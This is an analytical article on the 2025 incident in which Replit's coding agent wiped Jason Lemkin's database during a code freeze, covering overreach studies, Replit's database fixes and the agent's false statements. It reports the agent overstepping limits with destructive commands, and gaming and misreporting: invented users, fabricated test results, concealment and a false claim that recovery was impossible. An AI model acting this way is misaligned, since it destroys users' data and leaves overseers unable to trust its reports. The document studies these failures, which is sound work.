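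For 76 of these scenarios they wrote two versions of the prompt, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. Without the block, the share of scenarios in which the agent overreached rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with GLM-4.6.

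Models of this general type therefore usually follow a written limit. Qu and colleagues think they do so shallowly, by matching their actions to the sentence that states the limit instead of working out from the task what the user would want. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) repeats that interpretation. If it is right, a clearly worded freeze in the model's context should have worked most of the time. That makes a problem with how Lemkin's freeze reached the model or applied to databases more likely, though his agent may also have committed one of the few violations that occur anyway.

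The size of the effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues repeated the MiniMax runs that had no consent block, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1 per cent. When they varied several other features of the scenarios at once, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A consent block written for the specific task is also a stronger cue than a standing order in a project file when the user keeps approving exceptions.

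### Explanations inside the model

If the agent had the freeze in its context and still ran a forbidden command, calling that disobedience would usually imply that it registered the order and set it aside. An agent can also run a forbidden command for more mundane reasons.

One explanation is that the goal of repairing the application outweighed the instruction to leave it alone. Lemkin wanted a working product and no unapproved changes, and the text the model worked from included both wishes. A user in the Replit forum discussion described an agent with underlying instructions to "get on and fix stuff". He warned that such an agent could treat a request to find errors and work through them together as a request to find and fix them. This is a customer's description of Replit's instructions, but it fits well with two accounts of the incident, in which the forbidden action was an attempted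 repair. The agent said it ran the push because its queries came back empty, while maxbond's version is that it was trying to get a test to pass.

Lemkin came to hold a version of this view. On the second podcast he said that Claude's main goal is to solve problems and satisfy the user, and that it tries when asked once, begins to cheat when asked twice, and "goes off the rails and makes stuff up" when asked a third time. He gave no counts to support this pattern, and he extended it to the whole industry after ten days with one product. His account fits the invented people and the false test reports better than the deletion. Emptying a database satisfies nobody, so the deletion fits only as a side effect of some other attempt to please him.

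Another possibility is that the instruction lost influence over a long session. Lemkin spent more than a hundred hours on the project, and as a conversation grows, an early instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model works from. Some tools also shorten or summarise old messages to make room. Lemkin's remedy of opening a new window after three requests assumes that something like this happens. But an instruction in a file that the software reloads each time would not weaken in the same way, and the breach of 20 July came in the first exchange of the day. Unless Replit carried over the previous day's conversation, the session was probably too short for this to happen. The repair explanation does not require a long session, since an agent built to fix things can start fixing on the first message.

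Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, partly blames Lemkin's manner. *Do not yell at the language model* argues that a model produces plausible text by adopting the persona of someone who might write it. Training sets much of that persona, but the conversation can shift it, and the shift reinforces itself because each message the model sends influences the next. A visible mistake moves the model from "competent assistant" towards "incompetent assistant", a persona for which further mistakes are more plausible. Making the model confess and apologise then adds more evidence of incompetence to the conversation. Goedecke recommends correcting the error briefly and moving on, starting a new conversation, or editing the message before the mistake.

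The persona explanation can account for the deletion itself only if the scolding came first, and it did. Tom's Hardware puts the apology letter on day 8 of the experiment, before the deletion was discovered on day 9, and Athrappully also links the letter to the complaints of 17 July. The day before that, Lemkin had got the model to admit to being "lazy and deceptive".

The scolding cannot explain how the trouble started, because the agent was already inventing people and overwriting data on 13 July, three days before the first admissions. At most, the scolding made an existing tendency worse. There is also some evidence against a gradual loss of competence. Lemkin wrote that the rewriting on the day of the apology letter had made the core pages "much better", and Tom's Hardware reports that he ended that day still pleased with the agent's ideas and its writing.

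Goedecke argues that errors in the context lead to more errors, and that reproaches and apologies add to the effect. He reports no measurements, but an experiment could test the two claims separately. A researcher could give an agent the same database task after three histories: one with no errors, one in which the user corrects an error in one sentence, and one in which the user demands a confession and an apology. If the agent did equally bad work after the second and third histories, the errors would be responsible and the reproaches would not matter. Lemkin's session cannot distinguish the two effects because it contained both errors and reproaches.

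The best supported of these explanations is that the agent was attempting a repair, since that would explain both the push it admitted to and the breach of 20 July. However, much of the support comes from the agent's own description of its reasons, which is poor evidence.

### How often coding agents exceed their instructions

Measurements from 2026 give some idea of how unusual such behaviour is. Besides the paired test, Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on 500 scenarios, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands with six models between them. They switched off the controls that ask users to approve risky commands. The agents overreached in 10.8 per cent of runs on average, but the rate depended heavily on the framework, the software that gives a model its tools and determines when it stops to ask the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached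 in 1.1 per cent of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7 per cent inside Claude Code.

In *SNARE*, an overlapping team (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to provoke overreach instead of sampling it evenly. They ran 10,000 trials on the same four frameworks with five models. Their program learned which types of scenario most often led each agent to overreach and ran more trials on those, adding small pressures to the prompts and files. Agents overreached in 19.51 per cent of runs, from 4.8 per cent for the most resistant pairing of framework and model to 57.2 per cent for the least. The framework accounted for 56 per cent of the explained variation, the model for 21 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23.

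The papers agree that the framework matters most but disagree about which frameworks are safe, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show:

| Framework | Overreach in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Overreach in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands ranks best in the first paper and worst in the second. The second team also counted any net addition or deletion of files as overreach, even one the user would have welcomed, which may explain part of the reversal. They describe their figures as the rate at which their method can elicit the behaviour, not the rate in ordinary use. The first paper's rules overcounted too. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one category of scenario, though the rules had missed no real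 overreach.

These results make the deletion less surprising in one respect, because a small chance of overreach on each request adds up over many requests. If the chance is p and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 3.9 per cent that Sonnet 4.6 showed with its limits spelled out, the chance of a violation passes 50 per cent at 18 requests and reaches 86 per cent at 50. Lemkin must have made far more than 50. Somebody who relies on a typed freeze for that long should expect the agent to break it, even if the model is not unusually prone to overreach.

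The results are also evidence against blaming the model alone. The same model behaved very differently depending on the product around it, so a violation by Replit's agent reflects Replit's tools and instructions as well as Anthropic's training. How much each contributed is unknown, because neither team tested Replit's agent or the Claude 4 models of 2025, and the reversal for OpenHands shows that it would be unsafe to guess.

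A rate also cannot establish what happened on 17 July. Both papers cite the Replit deletion as a real instance of the behaviour they measure, but neither investigated it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues say it happened during a "deployment task". They attribute an incident post-mortem to Masad, but the address they give for it belongs to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Under their definition, an action is overeager only if the user's prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly. If the records were lost in a migration that Lemkin's request required, their opening example does not meet that definition.

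## The shared database and Replit's fixes

Whichever operation emptied Lemkin's tables, and whatever the model made of the freeze, the command did harm only because it reached the real records. People who blame the platform argue from that fact:

1. Replit applications used one database for both development and live data.
2. The agent could write to that database while it was building.
3. No confirmation step or lock stood between its commands and the data.
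4. A separate production database would have kept the live records safe whatever the model did.
5. So the design of the platform caused the loss.

This argument holds without the missing log because a schema push, a migration, a careless test and an unbounded delete all reach the database by the same route. A barrier on that route would have stopped any of them.

### The single database

Replit has conceded the first premise. Its post of 21 July 2025, *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, opens by saying that Replit apps had used a single database until then, according to the extract on the news aggregator PulseAugur. Replit's current documentation also says that unintended changes in development could affect production applications under the old arrangement.

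A Replit project stores its database's address in a setting named `DATABASE_URL`. In July 2025, the agent's commands and the published application used the same address. If a customer with a booking site asked the agent to clear test data, the agent's `DELETE` statement would run on the table that held the real bookings. With separate databases, `DATABASE_URL` has one value in development and another in the published application, so the same statement reaches only the development copy. This protection doesn't depend on the model identifying which database it is using or applying any instruction about it.

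Copies of a project shared the database too. In the forum thread *Remix an app uses the same database on new app*, customers found that a copied project kept using the original's data, although the database pane looked empty. One of them said they had "almost wrecked a perfectly good app". On 15 July, Lemkin began isolating each day's changes. If he did that by copying the project, the copies may have protected his code but not his data.

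Masad conceded the second premise when he wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. The evidence for the third is less direct. An agent that can type commands can answer Drizzle Kit's warning prompts itself or switch them off, and nobody has described any other check that Replit had in place. *Replit Agent Security Risks*, a later security assessment by Adversa AI, found no approval step for individual commands in the development environment, so there probably wasn't one in 2025 either.

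### Masad's diagnosis

Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a 20 July post embedded by NDTV. That wording places the fault in what the system allowed. In the published parts of the statement, he did not say that the model had malfunctioned or suggest that Lemkin had misused the product.

Masad said his team had worked over the weekend and had started rolling out automatic separation of the databases "to prevent this categorically". The Stack quotes him as saying that staging environments were "in the works, too". He added that backups existed and that users could restore a project's whole state with one click. The agent had lacked access to "the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports, and Replit was rolling out a fix. To address the complaints about the code freeze, the company was working on a mode for planning or chat only. Athrappully quotes the end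 of the post, in which Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, as soon as he saw the complaint, and promised the refund and the postmortem.

The statement is about the best public evidence one could expect that the agent could reach live data, because it was embarrassing for the company to admit. It is weaker evidence that the database arrangement mattered more than the model's conduct. Replit could change its own databases within weeks but could not retrain Anthropic's models, so it had a reason to prefer the diagnosis it could act on. Masad also gave this diagnosis before the investigation that was meant to establish what had happened.

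The closest thing to the promised postmortem is Replit's 29 July post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), from Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs, describes the post as a list of safety features meant to prevent a repeat of Lemkin's experience. The summary includes no command, timeline or explanation of why the agent acted. The original post is only 589 words long.

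Masad also spoke to Fast Company, which headlined the interview "What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". In the opening, reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Fast Company wrote that the incident was "not a catastrophic software failure" and that the danger lay in vibe coders overestimating or misunderstanding their agents. This is gentler on Replit than Masad's own post. Briefly's *Replit CEO*, a short digest of the same article, repeats the agent's count of lost records and its confession. Neither the opening nor the digest includes an answer from Masad about the cause, so the interview adds only its framing to the public evidence.

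### What each fix assumes

Every remedy implies a view of what went wrong. The table compares the five that Masad mentioned.

| Fix | What it assumes went wrong | When it shipped | Effect it would have had on this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Commands run in development could reach live data | Beta for new applications on 21 July 2025; existing ones later | Prevented it, if the records were in a published application's production database |
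| One-click restore | The agent makes mistakes and users need a way back | Before the deletion; Replit has since changed it | Shortened it |
| Documentation search | The agent didn't know what Replit could do | Promised on 20 July 2025, in place by 29 July | Probably shortened it |
| Planning-only mode | Users couldn't talk to the agent without letting it act | Between 29 July and about 1 October 2025 | Prevented it only if Lemkin had switched the mode on before the fatal command |
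| Staging | Changes reached the live application without a rehearsal | After July 2025; now available as "publish previews" | Neither |

Of Replit's fixes, the separation of development and production databases matters most. SaaStr's article on the fixes says that this separation would have prevented the deletion "entirely". That is true for an application already in use, but Lemkin's had not launched. Replit now creates a production database only when the user publishes the application. Until then, every record is in the development database, where the agent can freely create and change tables.

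Lemkin may have published the application privately to test it. Masad's phrase "production database" suggests that Lemkin had, though Replit might have used the term anyway, since each application had only one database. If Lemkin hadn't published it, the fix would have made no difference, because the agent could still have emptied the same tables and Lemkin would still have recovered them by rolling back.

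Publishing would not have protected everything either. Replit can copy the development data into the new production database when the user first publishes, but later publications carry over changes to table structure but not new records. Suppose Lemkin had published on 14 July with 700 executives in the database, and the agent had added another 506 while building over the next three days. The production database would have held 700 and the development database 1,206. A deletion in development would have left the 700 in production but destroyed the only copies of the other 506.

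Lemkin's complaint that preview and development shared a database is still literally true, because everything in Replit's project editor, including the preview, runs on the development database. By "preview", Lemkin probably meant the live version. If he did mean the preview, he was relying on a separation that Replit has never introduced.

Planning mode addresses a different fault. Replit's announcement, *Introducing Plan Mode*, describes a space for discussing ideas and outlining tasks without changing the codebase, and renames the ordinary way of working "Build mode". The 29 July post still listed the feature as planned, and Sawers (2026) links to a news report about it dated 1 October 2025, so Replit released it between those dates, after the separate databases had gone into beta.

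Planning mode would have been a suitable safeguard against the breach of 20 July. Whether it would have helped on the night of 17 July depends on when the records disappeared. If they disappeared after Lemkin had finished work and declared a freeze, while he was still asking questions, planning mode could have stopped the agent from acting on those questions. If they disappeared while the agent was rewriting the core pages, planning mode would not have been an option, because Lemkin needed Build mode for the rewrite.

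SaaStr's article makes a similar point, that a chat-only mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". A company's freeze holds until somebody with authority lifts it, whereas a planning mode lasts only until the user next wants something done. Adversa AI found a related gap in that the user approves a plan as a whole and the agent then runs each command without further approval. A plan to "update the contacts page" could include a migration the user never considered.

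The restore feature and the documentation search could not have affected what triggered the deletion, since both are used after something has gone wrong. Staging is for testing an app before publication, and this loss happened during development. Staging could have helped only if the staging copy had its own database, and in that case the protection would have come from separating the databases.

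### How the arrangement works in 2026

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can read live data through a read replica, an automatically updated copy that accepts no changes. In the editor and the agent's sessions, `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database, while the published application has its own value. Unlike the freeze Lemkin typed to the agent, these are technical restrictions.

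The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production, through Drizzle Kit, when the user publishes. Replit flags any that could remove data, offers to test the application on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. Thom's article explains that the company chose a deterministic program for this step, which always produces the same result from the same pair of schemas. A language model might write a different migration on each attempt.

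This protection depends on the kind of mistake. An unbounded delete or a test that clears a table removes rows without changing the schema, so publishing does not repeat the damage in the live database. Publishing does apply a bad schema change, and a renamed table still loses its live rows if the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing.

The protection then depends on whether the user understands a warning. A database administrator would stop at the words "drop table", but someone who has never written code and wants to see the new page live after ten hours with an agent may well press the button. A publish preview helps that person, since an empty contacts page is much easier to recognise than a dangerous line of SQL, but the preview is optional.

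The agent can also change live data indirectly, because it writes the code of the published application, which can write to production. For example, the agent might add a routine that clears the contacts table and fills it with sample data each time the program starts. This is harmless and convenient in development, but after publication the routine would do the same to the live table. A check that compares schemas would not detect the problem, because the schema would not have changed.

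Users can now restore data more precisely, but recovering a whole application takes more steps. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a user can return a development database to any checkpoint, and a production database to any moment in the past 7 days on the Core plan or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. But the production database and the application's code have to be restored separately. Anyone who wants both has to restore the data, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. Masad's "one-click restore" of an entire project therefore doesn't describe how customers now recover a live application.

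Replit has gone further in making the agent's work reversible. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (Replit, 2025) describes versioned databases and near-instant copies of a project's files, which let an agent try changes in isolation and discard them. With this design, Replit accepts that the agent will sometimes do damage and tries to make that damage easy to undo.

### The case that the separation came late

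Critics did not consider the separate databases an innovation. Techjectory (2025), a consultancy, wrote that the deletion was not "an AI agent problem" but a failure to separate environments, and that such failures were nothing new. A virus on a developer's machine, or a developer who forgets which database is connected, could do the same damage. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already know rather than rely on guardrails built into the AI. Replit's own account is close to this view, since Thom's article describes separate databases as standard development practice.

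There is also evidence that Replit knew about the problem before the deletion. Plushcap's summary of an earlier Replit post about safe vibe coding says that the company was already introducing separate development and production databases. The summary is undated, but it also mentions a new security scan that Replit (2025) announced in its 16 May changelog, so the post probably appeared about two months before the deletion. The SaaStr incident therefore more likely hurried the release than prompted the change, although Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says that it prompted the change. Replit could hardly have designed and built the feature in the three days between Lemkin's complaint and the beta.

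The same early post says that Replit was isolating the agent at the operating-system level so that it could not accidentally erase key files. Its engineers had started protecting files before the database was safe, and they evidently regarded accidental erasure by the agent as a risk worth guarding against, so it is difficult to call the deletion unforeseeable.

In Replit's defence, a single database is easier for a beginner. With two, someone has to apply each schema change made in one to the other without losing data, which professionals do with scripts and careful checking. A customer who doesn't know what a schema is can't do that, so Replit had to automate the process before it could offer separate databases to everyone. This explains much of the delay, but not why the agent kept unrestricted access to live data in the meantime. By late January 2025, some customers had created a second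 database with an outside provider and had the agent connect it, so a cruder separation was possible more than five months before the deletion.

The rollout was also uneven. heise online reported that the change would reach all applications within weeks without users having to do anything. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a customer noticed that Replit had relabelled a database as "Development" although it held real users' data and the customer could see no production database. Another participant explained that so far only the interface had changed. According to Replit's documentation, users with applications on the older hosting service, Neon, create the production database themselves by turning on a setting when they publish. Replit shut down the last databases shared by copied projects only on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. In its guide to shared database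 migration, Replit tells affected owners to publish again with a new production database and copy their data into it.

Some experienced customers still find the design too simple. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, one argues that many "old-timers" would want at least three stages: development, staging and production. Another, who began working with databases in 1989, complains in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* that there was no way to do "databases 101 stuff" such as converting a free-text column into a fixed list of options while correcting the existing entries. Publish previews have since addressed part of the first complaint. The second matters for safety because people who cannot make a necessary change through the approved route tend to look for another, and Replit lets users turn on editing and alter production data by hand.

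### Why the agent acted at all

These criticisms show that Replit left out a barrier it should have had. The main objection to the platform account is that the missing barrier explains why the command did damage but not why the agent issued it. The same arrangement was standard for Replit applications in July 2025, and most of them did not lose their data on the night of 17 July, so something particular to Lemkin's session must explain the difference.

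With separate databases, the agent would still have emptied the tables it could access, and it could still have broken the code freeze and misinformed Lemkin about recovery. Techjectory's comparison with viruses and forgetful developers shows that the shared database was dangerous for many reasons, but it doesn't show that the agent behaved acceptably.

Several of the people TechTarget interviewed therefore saw a problem that went beyond Replit. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said unreliability was a problem with the whole generation of technology, "across all models and companies that provide agent tools". Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group, said that a model predicts what sounds right and has no wider picture to check it against. If they are right, a customer who left Replit for a competitor would have the same problem.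 But neither of these general views about language models explains this particular command. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* points out that it is hard to know exactly why such models make the decisions they do, and not having the log makes it harder.

Defenders of the platform account can reply that Replit made the agent as well as the database, so its decisions partly explain the agent's conduct. Replit chose the models, wrote the standing instructions and decided when the agent had to stop and ask. The reply is fair, and it fits the later experiments in which the same model behaved very differently in different frameworks. But this criticism is separate from the one about the shared database, and Replit's fixes barely address it. Documentation search gives the agent better information about Replit, and planning mode takes away its tools while the user leaves it on. None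 of the five fixes requires the agent to stop before running a destructive command during ordinary building.

The barrier is still the better place to start for preventing another loss. It keeps bad commands from reaching live records even if nobody understands why the model issues them, and it works equally well whether the agent errs once a year or once a day. But it protects only data that the customer has moved into production. Someone who has spent nine days building an application and hasn't yet published it has only one database, and the agent has full access to it.

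## Why the agent said recovery was impossible

After admitting that it had deleted the records, the agent told Lemkin that he could not get them back. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Lemkin first explained the agent's claim as a lie. Masad attributed it to the agent's lack of the right documentation, and SFist reports that Replit also attributed it to "hallucination", meaning that the model had made it up.

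### The false statements in order

The claim about recovery was one of several false or doubtful statements, and some of the others came days before the deletion.

| Date (2025) | What the agent did or wrote | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 July | Added invented people to the database and produced fake reports | Lemkin found them |
| By 16 July | Made up test results | The agent admitted it under questioning |
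| 17–18 July | Reported that unit tests had passed | Lemkin said they had not |
| 18 July | Wrote that something had cleared the data since his last login | It later blamed itself |
| 18 July | Wrote that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version | The rollback worked |
| 18 July | Wrote that it had "panicked", and scored the damage at 95 out of 100 | Nobody can check either |

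Later accounts often present the 4,000 fictional people as an attempt to hide the deletion. The Cybernews headline lists the wiped database, then the 4,000 users, then the lies to cover its tracks. SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, added to the confusion by writing that Replit had deleted the database and "fabricated replacement data to cover up bugs". The word "replacement" suggests that the records filled the gap left by the deletion, although the sentence is about hiding bugs.

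The agent almost certainly invented the fictional people before the deletion. According to Gil, it was inventing people by day four, and Lemkin noticed on 14 July that it was making up data again, according to Evoke Security's day-by-day timeline (2025). The figure of 4,000 comes from Lemkin's LinkedIn video. If that video is a clip from 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), which came out on the morning of 17 July, he was describing records that existed before the deletion.

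The agent's count of the losses also supports this. The agent listed 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, about 2,400 records in all, so those tables can't have held 4,000 fictional people on the night of 17 July. Either Lemkin had already deleted the fictional people or they were stored somewhere else. Nobody has published when the agent created any of them, so it may have invented more later, but those did not disguise the loss, because Lemkin found the database empty.

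### Lies, confabulation and outdated knowledge

The same false statement can be a lie, a confabulation or the result of outdated knowledge. Suppose a hotel guest asks about late trains, and the receptionist says the last one leaves at ten, although the railway added a later one last month. The receptionist is lying if they know about the new train and want to sell a room. They are confabulating if they have never looked at a timetable but answer confidently anyway. If they learned last year's timetable, their knowledge is outdated.

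A lie therefore requires a speaker who knows the truth and means to mislead. Both conditions are hard to define for a language model. One workable test of knowledge is whether the correct information was in the text the model was working from, or whether the model reliably gives it in response to a neutral question. A false answer would be evidence of intent if it served a goal the model was pursuing and no longer appeared once that goal was removed.

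The rollback claim had two parts, which need to be tested separately. According to Lemkin's post, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that Replit's built-in rollback did not support databases, and that recovery was impossible in this case because it had destroyed all the database versions. Outdated information about the product could explain the first part, but no documentation could have covered the second, which was about what had happened that night. The two parts are also hard to reconcile, because a rollback feature that had never covered databases would have kept no database versions to destroy.

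### What a rollback could do in July 2025

The first part had been true until two months earlier. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that Replit used to offer rollback only for code, through the version-control program Git. In May 2025, Replit launched App History, which added the state of the database to each checkpoint using branching, a feature of the hosting service Neon.

When a database changes, Neon writes the changed parts to new storage instead of overwriting the earlier versions, which it typically keeps for up to seven days. A branch is a second database that starts from a chosen moment in that history. Neon can create one almost instantly because the branch initially reads the existing stored data instead of copying it.

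Suppose the agent had created a checkpoint at nine in the evening and emptied the tables at eleven. To restore the application, Replit would request a database branch from Neon dated to the nine o'clock checkpoint, and Neon would connect a temporary server to it. Replit would then load the code and the agent's memory from the same checkpoint. The user could try this earlier version without affecting the current one. If the user chose to keep it, the branch would replace the current database. The records of all 1,206 executives would be restored, but any record added between nine and eleven would be lost.

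This design also makes the second part of the claim very unlikely. Any operation that might have emptied Lemkin's tables, such as a `DELETE` statement or a schema push, would have changed only the newest state of the database. Neon would have added that change to its history and left the earlier states intact. To destroy them, the agent would have had to remove the history through Neon's own controls, and there is no public evidence that it tried to or had the access.

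### The evidence for missing knowledge

The dates support the idea that the agent's information about Replit was old. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models The Stack names, ends in March 2025. App History came out in May. Unless Replit supplied newer information in the agent's instructions or through a search tool, the model had to answer from training data that predated the feature.

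The launch announcement might not have helped much either. Replit's changelog entry for 16 May described "time travel" as a way to explore earlier versions of a project and recover from missteps, but did not mention databases.

Masad's statement that the agent lacked the proper internal documents fits these dates. He was defending his company's product, and Lemkin's later list of faults does not independently confirm the statement. But Replit knew which documents its agent could search, and it would have been odd for Masad to invent this defect.

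Replit's quick-start guide complicates this explanation. The Stack quotes it as saying that a rollback also reverses "any database changes". The Stack does not date the passage, but if Replit published it before the end of March, it may have been in the models' training data. Even then, a model can easily fail to reproduce a single sentence from a product manual.

The right answer about whether a rollback can restore live data has since changed again. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, and even then it restores only the development database. An agent would therefore be correct today to tell a customer that a rollback would not restore live data. On a platform that changes this quickly, a model relying on its training will eventually give wrong advice about recovery.

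Missing knowledge doesn't explain why the agent sounded so sure. An agent that only lacked the documents could have written that it didn't know whether a rollback covered the database, but Lemkin's agent stated that recovery was impossible and gave a false event as the reason. The best account is that the agent both had old information about the product, or none, and confabulated the destruction of the versions. Fortune reported that Lemkin was left with similar possibilities, that the agent had either fabricated its response or not known about the recovery options.

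### The case that the agent was deceiving him

Lemkin had some reason to write that the agent "hid and lied about it". The agent did not volunteer that it had deleted anything, and its first message attributed the empty database to something that had happened since his last login. It also claimed that the unit tests had passed. According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by Athrappully, he found out this was false only when a batch job failed and he pushed for an explanation. On a podcast about a week later, he complained that agents hide what they did and "use passive voice like it did with me", according to SaaStr.

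The first message about the empty database is the best evidence of concealment, but only if the deletion command and its output were still in the text the agent was working from. Otherwise, the agent may have reported a loss it could not explain.

The apology letter is weaker evidence that the agent covered up the deletion than it seems, because Tom's Hardware dates the letter to the day before Lemkin discovered the loss. The half-truths he saw in the letter must have concerned the invented data, the overwritten code and the test reports.

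The agent's claim that rollback was impossible is hard to explain as a lie. An agent trying to escape blame would have played down the damage or pointed Lemkin to the restore button. Instead, the agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of his data, which was worse than what it had done, and it had nothing obvious to gain if he believed it.

The case for deception is much stronger for the agent's behaviour before the deletion. Sample data is normal in an unfinished application and becomes misleading only when somebody passes it off as real. But the fake algorithm Gil describes is hard to explain as a memory error, because an agent has to write such code specifically to produce the expected output. The false test reports could be either deception or confabulation. If the agent saw the tests fail and reported that they had passed, it contradicted information it had, but if it never ran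 them, it confabulated. Lemkin's posts don't establish which happened.

On the podcast, he first said that Claude "lies" to make people happy. He then corrected himself, saying that it speaks truthfully about facts it has made up, which is a good description of confabulation.

### Confessions under pressure

Lemkin's other evidence of deception was that the agent had eventually admitted to lying on purpose. Goedecke read the original thread and thought it clear that Lemkin had routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making everything up.

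The wording of the main confession supports this. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent confirmed that it had. Its reply, which LatestLY quotes, repeated his phrases "the entire database", "without permission" and "code and action freeze", and added almost nothing to his description.

A chatbot will accept far less plausible descriptions of its own actions. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* records new conversations in which the blogger accused ChatGPT of things it had never done. It apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park, and it listed the steps it was already taking to deal with the dinosaurs. When the blogger made a more ordinary complaint, about bad advice on when to plant radishes, ChatGPT explained the reasoning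 behind advice it had not given.

ChatGPT had no record to consult in those conversations, whereas Lemkin's agent may have had hours of commands and output. So the demonstration shows only that a fluent apology with reasons is not evidence on its own. Questioning an agent can also bring out the truth. When questioned, Lemkin's agent admitted that it had made up data and test results, and Lemkin had seen the fake data himself.

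### What a model can report about itself

In August 2025 the journalist Benj Edwards used the rollback claim as an example in an Ars Technica article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, which Wired also published. He argued that a model has no special insight into its own errors. When someone asks why it did something, it generates a plausible explanation from its training and the conversation, much as it would for any other question. It cannot inspect its training or the software around it, and it has no reliable knowledge of its own capabilities. Edwards also thought that Lemkin's alarm had probably shaped the answer, because a worried question about whether the data is gone prompts an explanation of why it is.

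Experiments published in 2025 largely support him about a model's reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

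Models also misjudge their own performance, which matters because the rollback claim was partly about what the agent and its platform could do. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Google's Gemini recognised, on average, fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, thought a chatbot might do better with thousands or millions of trials.

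A further Anthropic experiment qualifies Edwards's argument. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as a particular word, into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. The models rarely reported an inserted concept when there was none.

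In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it had not. If he had also inserted the concept into the model's earlier processing, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. This suggests that a model can sometimes use its earlier internal state to judge what it meant to do. "No privileged view" is therefore slightly too strong, but an ability that fails four times out of five under favourable conditions is too unreliable to support a claim about the agent's motives on 17 July.

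Edwards's argument is weaker for actions. A coding agent's commands and their output are text, and the agent can read that text back, as anyone else could, while it remains in context. The command name in the confession therefore deserves more trust than the stated motive.

The agent gave a motive of that kind when it wrote, in one of its answers, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A Tom's Hardware reader, edzieba, replied that a model asked for its reasoning produces something common enough in its training text to be plausible, and that this text contains plenty of excuses for failure. People often write that they panicked when they explain a hasty mistake. Calling it panic adds no further cause to the sequence the agent described, in which its queries came back empty and it then ran a push. A log could confirm or refute that sequence.

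The score of 95 is even less informative, because Lemkin supplied the scale and the agent had nothing to measure on it. A researcher could test whether the number meant anything by giving the same model the same facts 20 times in new conversations. A spread from 70 to 100 would show that the score depended mostly on chance.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Replit may still have the evidence needed to decide among the three explanations of the rollback claim. The table lists what each predicts.

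| Evidence | Outdated knowledge | Confabulation | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text available to the model when it made the claim | An old description of code-only rollback, or nothing | Nothing on the subject | A current description of database rollback |
| Log of its commands | No check of the saved versions | No check of the saved versions | A check that found them intact |
| Its written reasoning, if Replit kept any | Mentions the old limit | Goes straight to an answer | Considers a rollback and decides to deny it |
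| Many reruns with current documentation added | The claim disappears | The claim becomes rarer or changes from run to run | The claim persists |

The third row could prove that the agent lied but could not rule it out, because the models in Chen's experiment often left the real influence out of their reasoning. The reruns would be more informative, particularly if someone also varied the tone of the question. If a calmly worded question produced "yes, try a rollback" and an angrily worded one produced "everything is gone", Edwards would be right about the effect of Lemkin's alarm.

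Questioning the agent again after the rollback would not have shown why it said recovery was impossible. A rollback returns the agent's conversation and memory to the earlier checkpoint, so once Lemkin had his data back, the agent's context would no longer have included the deletion or that claim. Any explanation it gave then would have depended on what he told it.

### The effect on the loss

The claim about recovery came too late to cause the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent. Vanlightly, a software engineer, observes that Lemkin got his data back because he went against the agent's advice.

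Lemkin had limited time to roll back the database. With a typical seven-day history, its state just before the deletion would have expired around 24 July. If he had believed the agent and spent the following week re-entering the records, he could have lost the originals permanently. Going back to 17 July would also have erased everything added since, so he would have lost more work with each day he continued.

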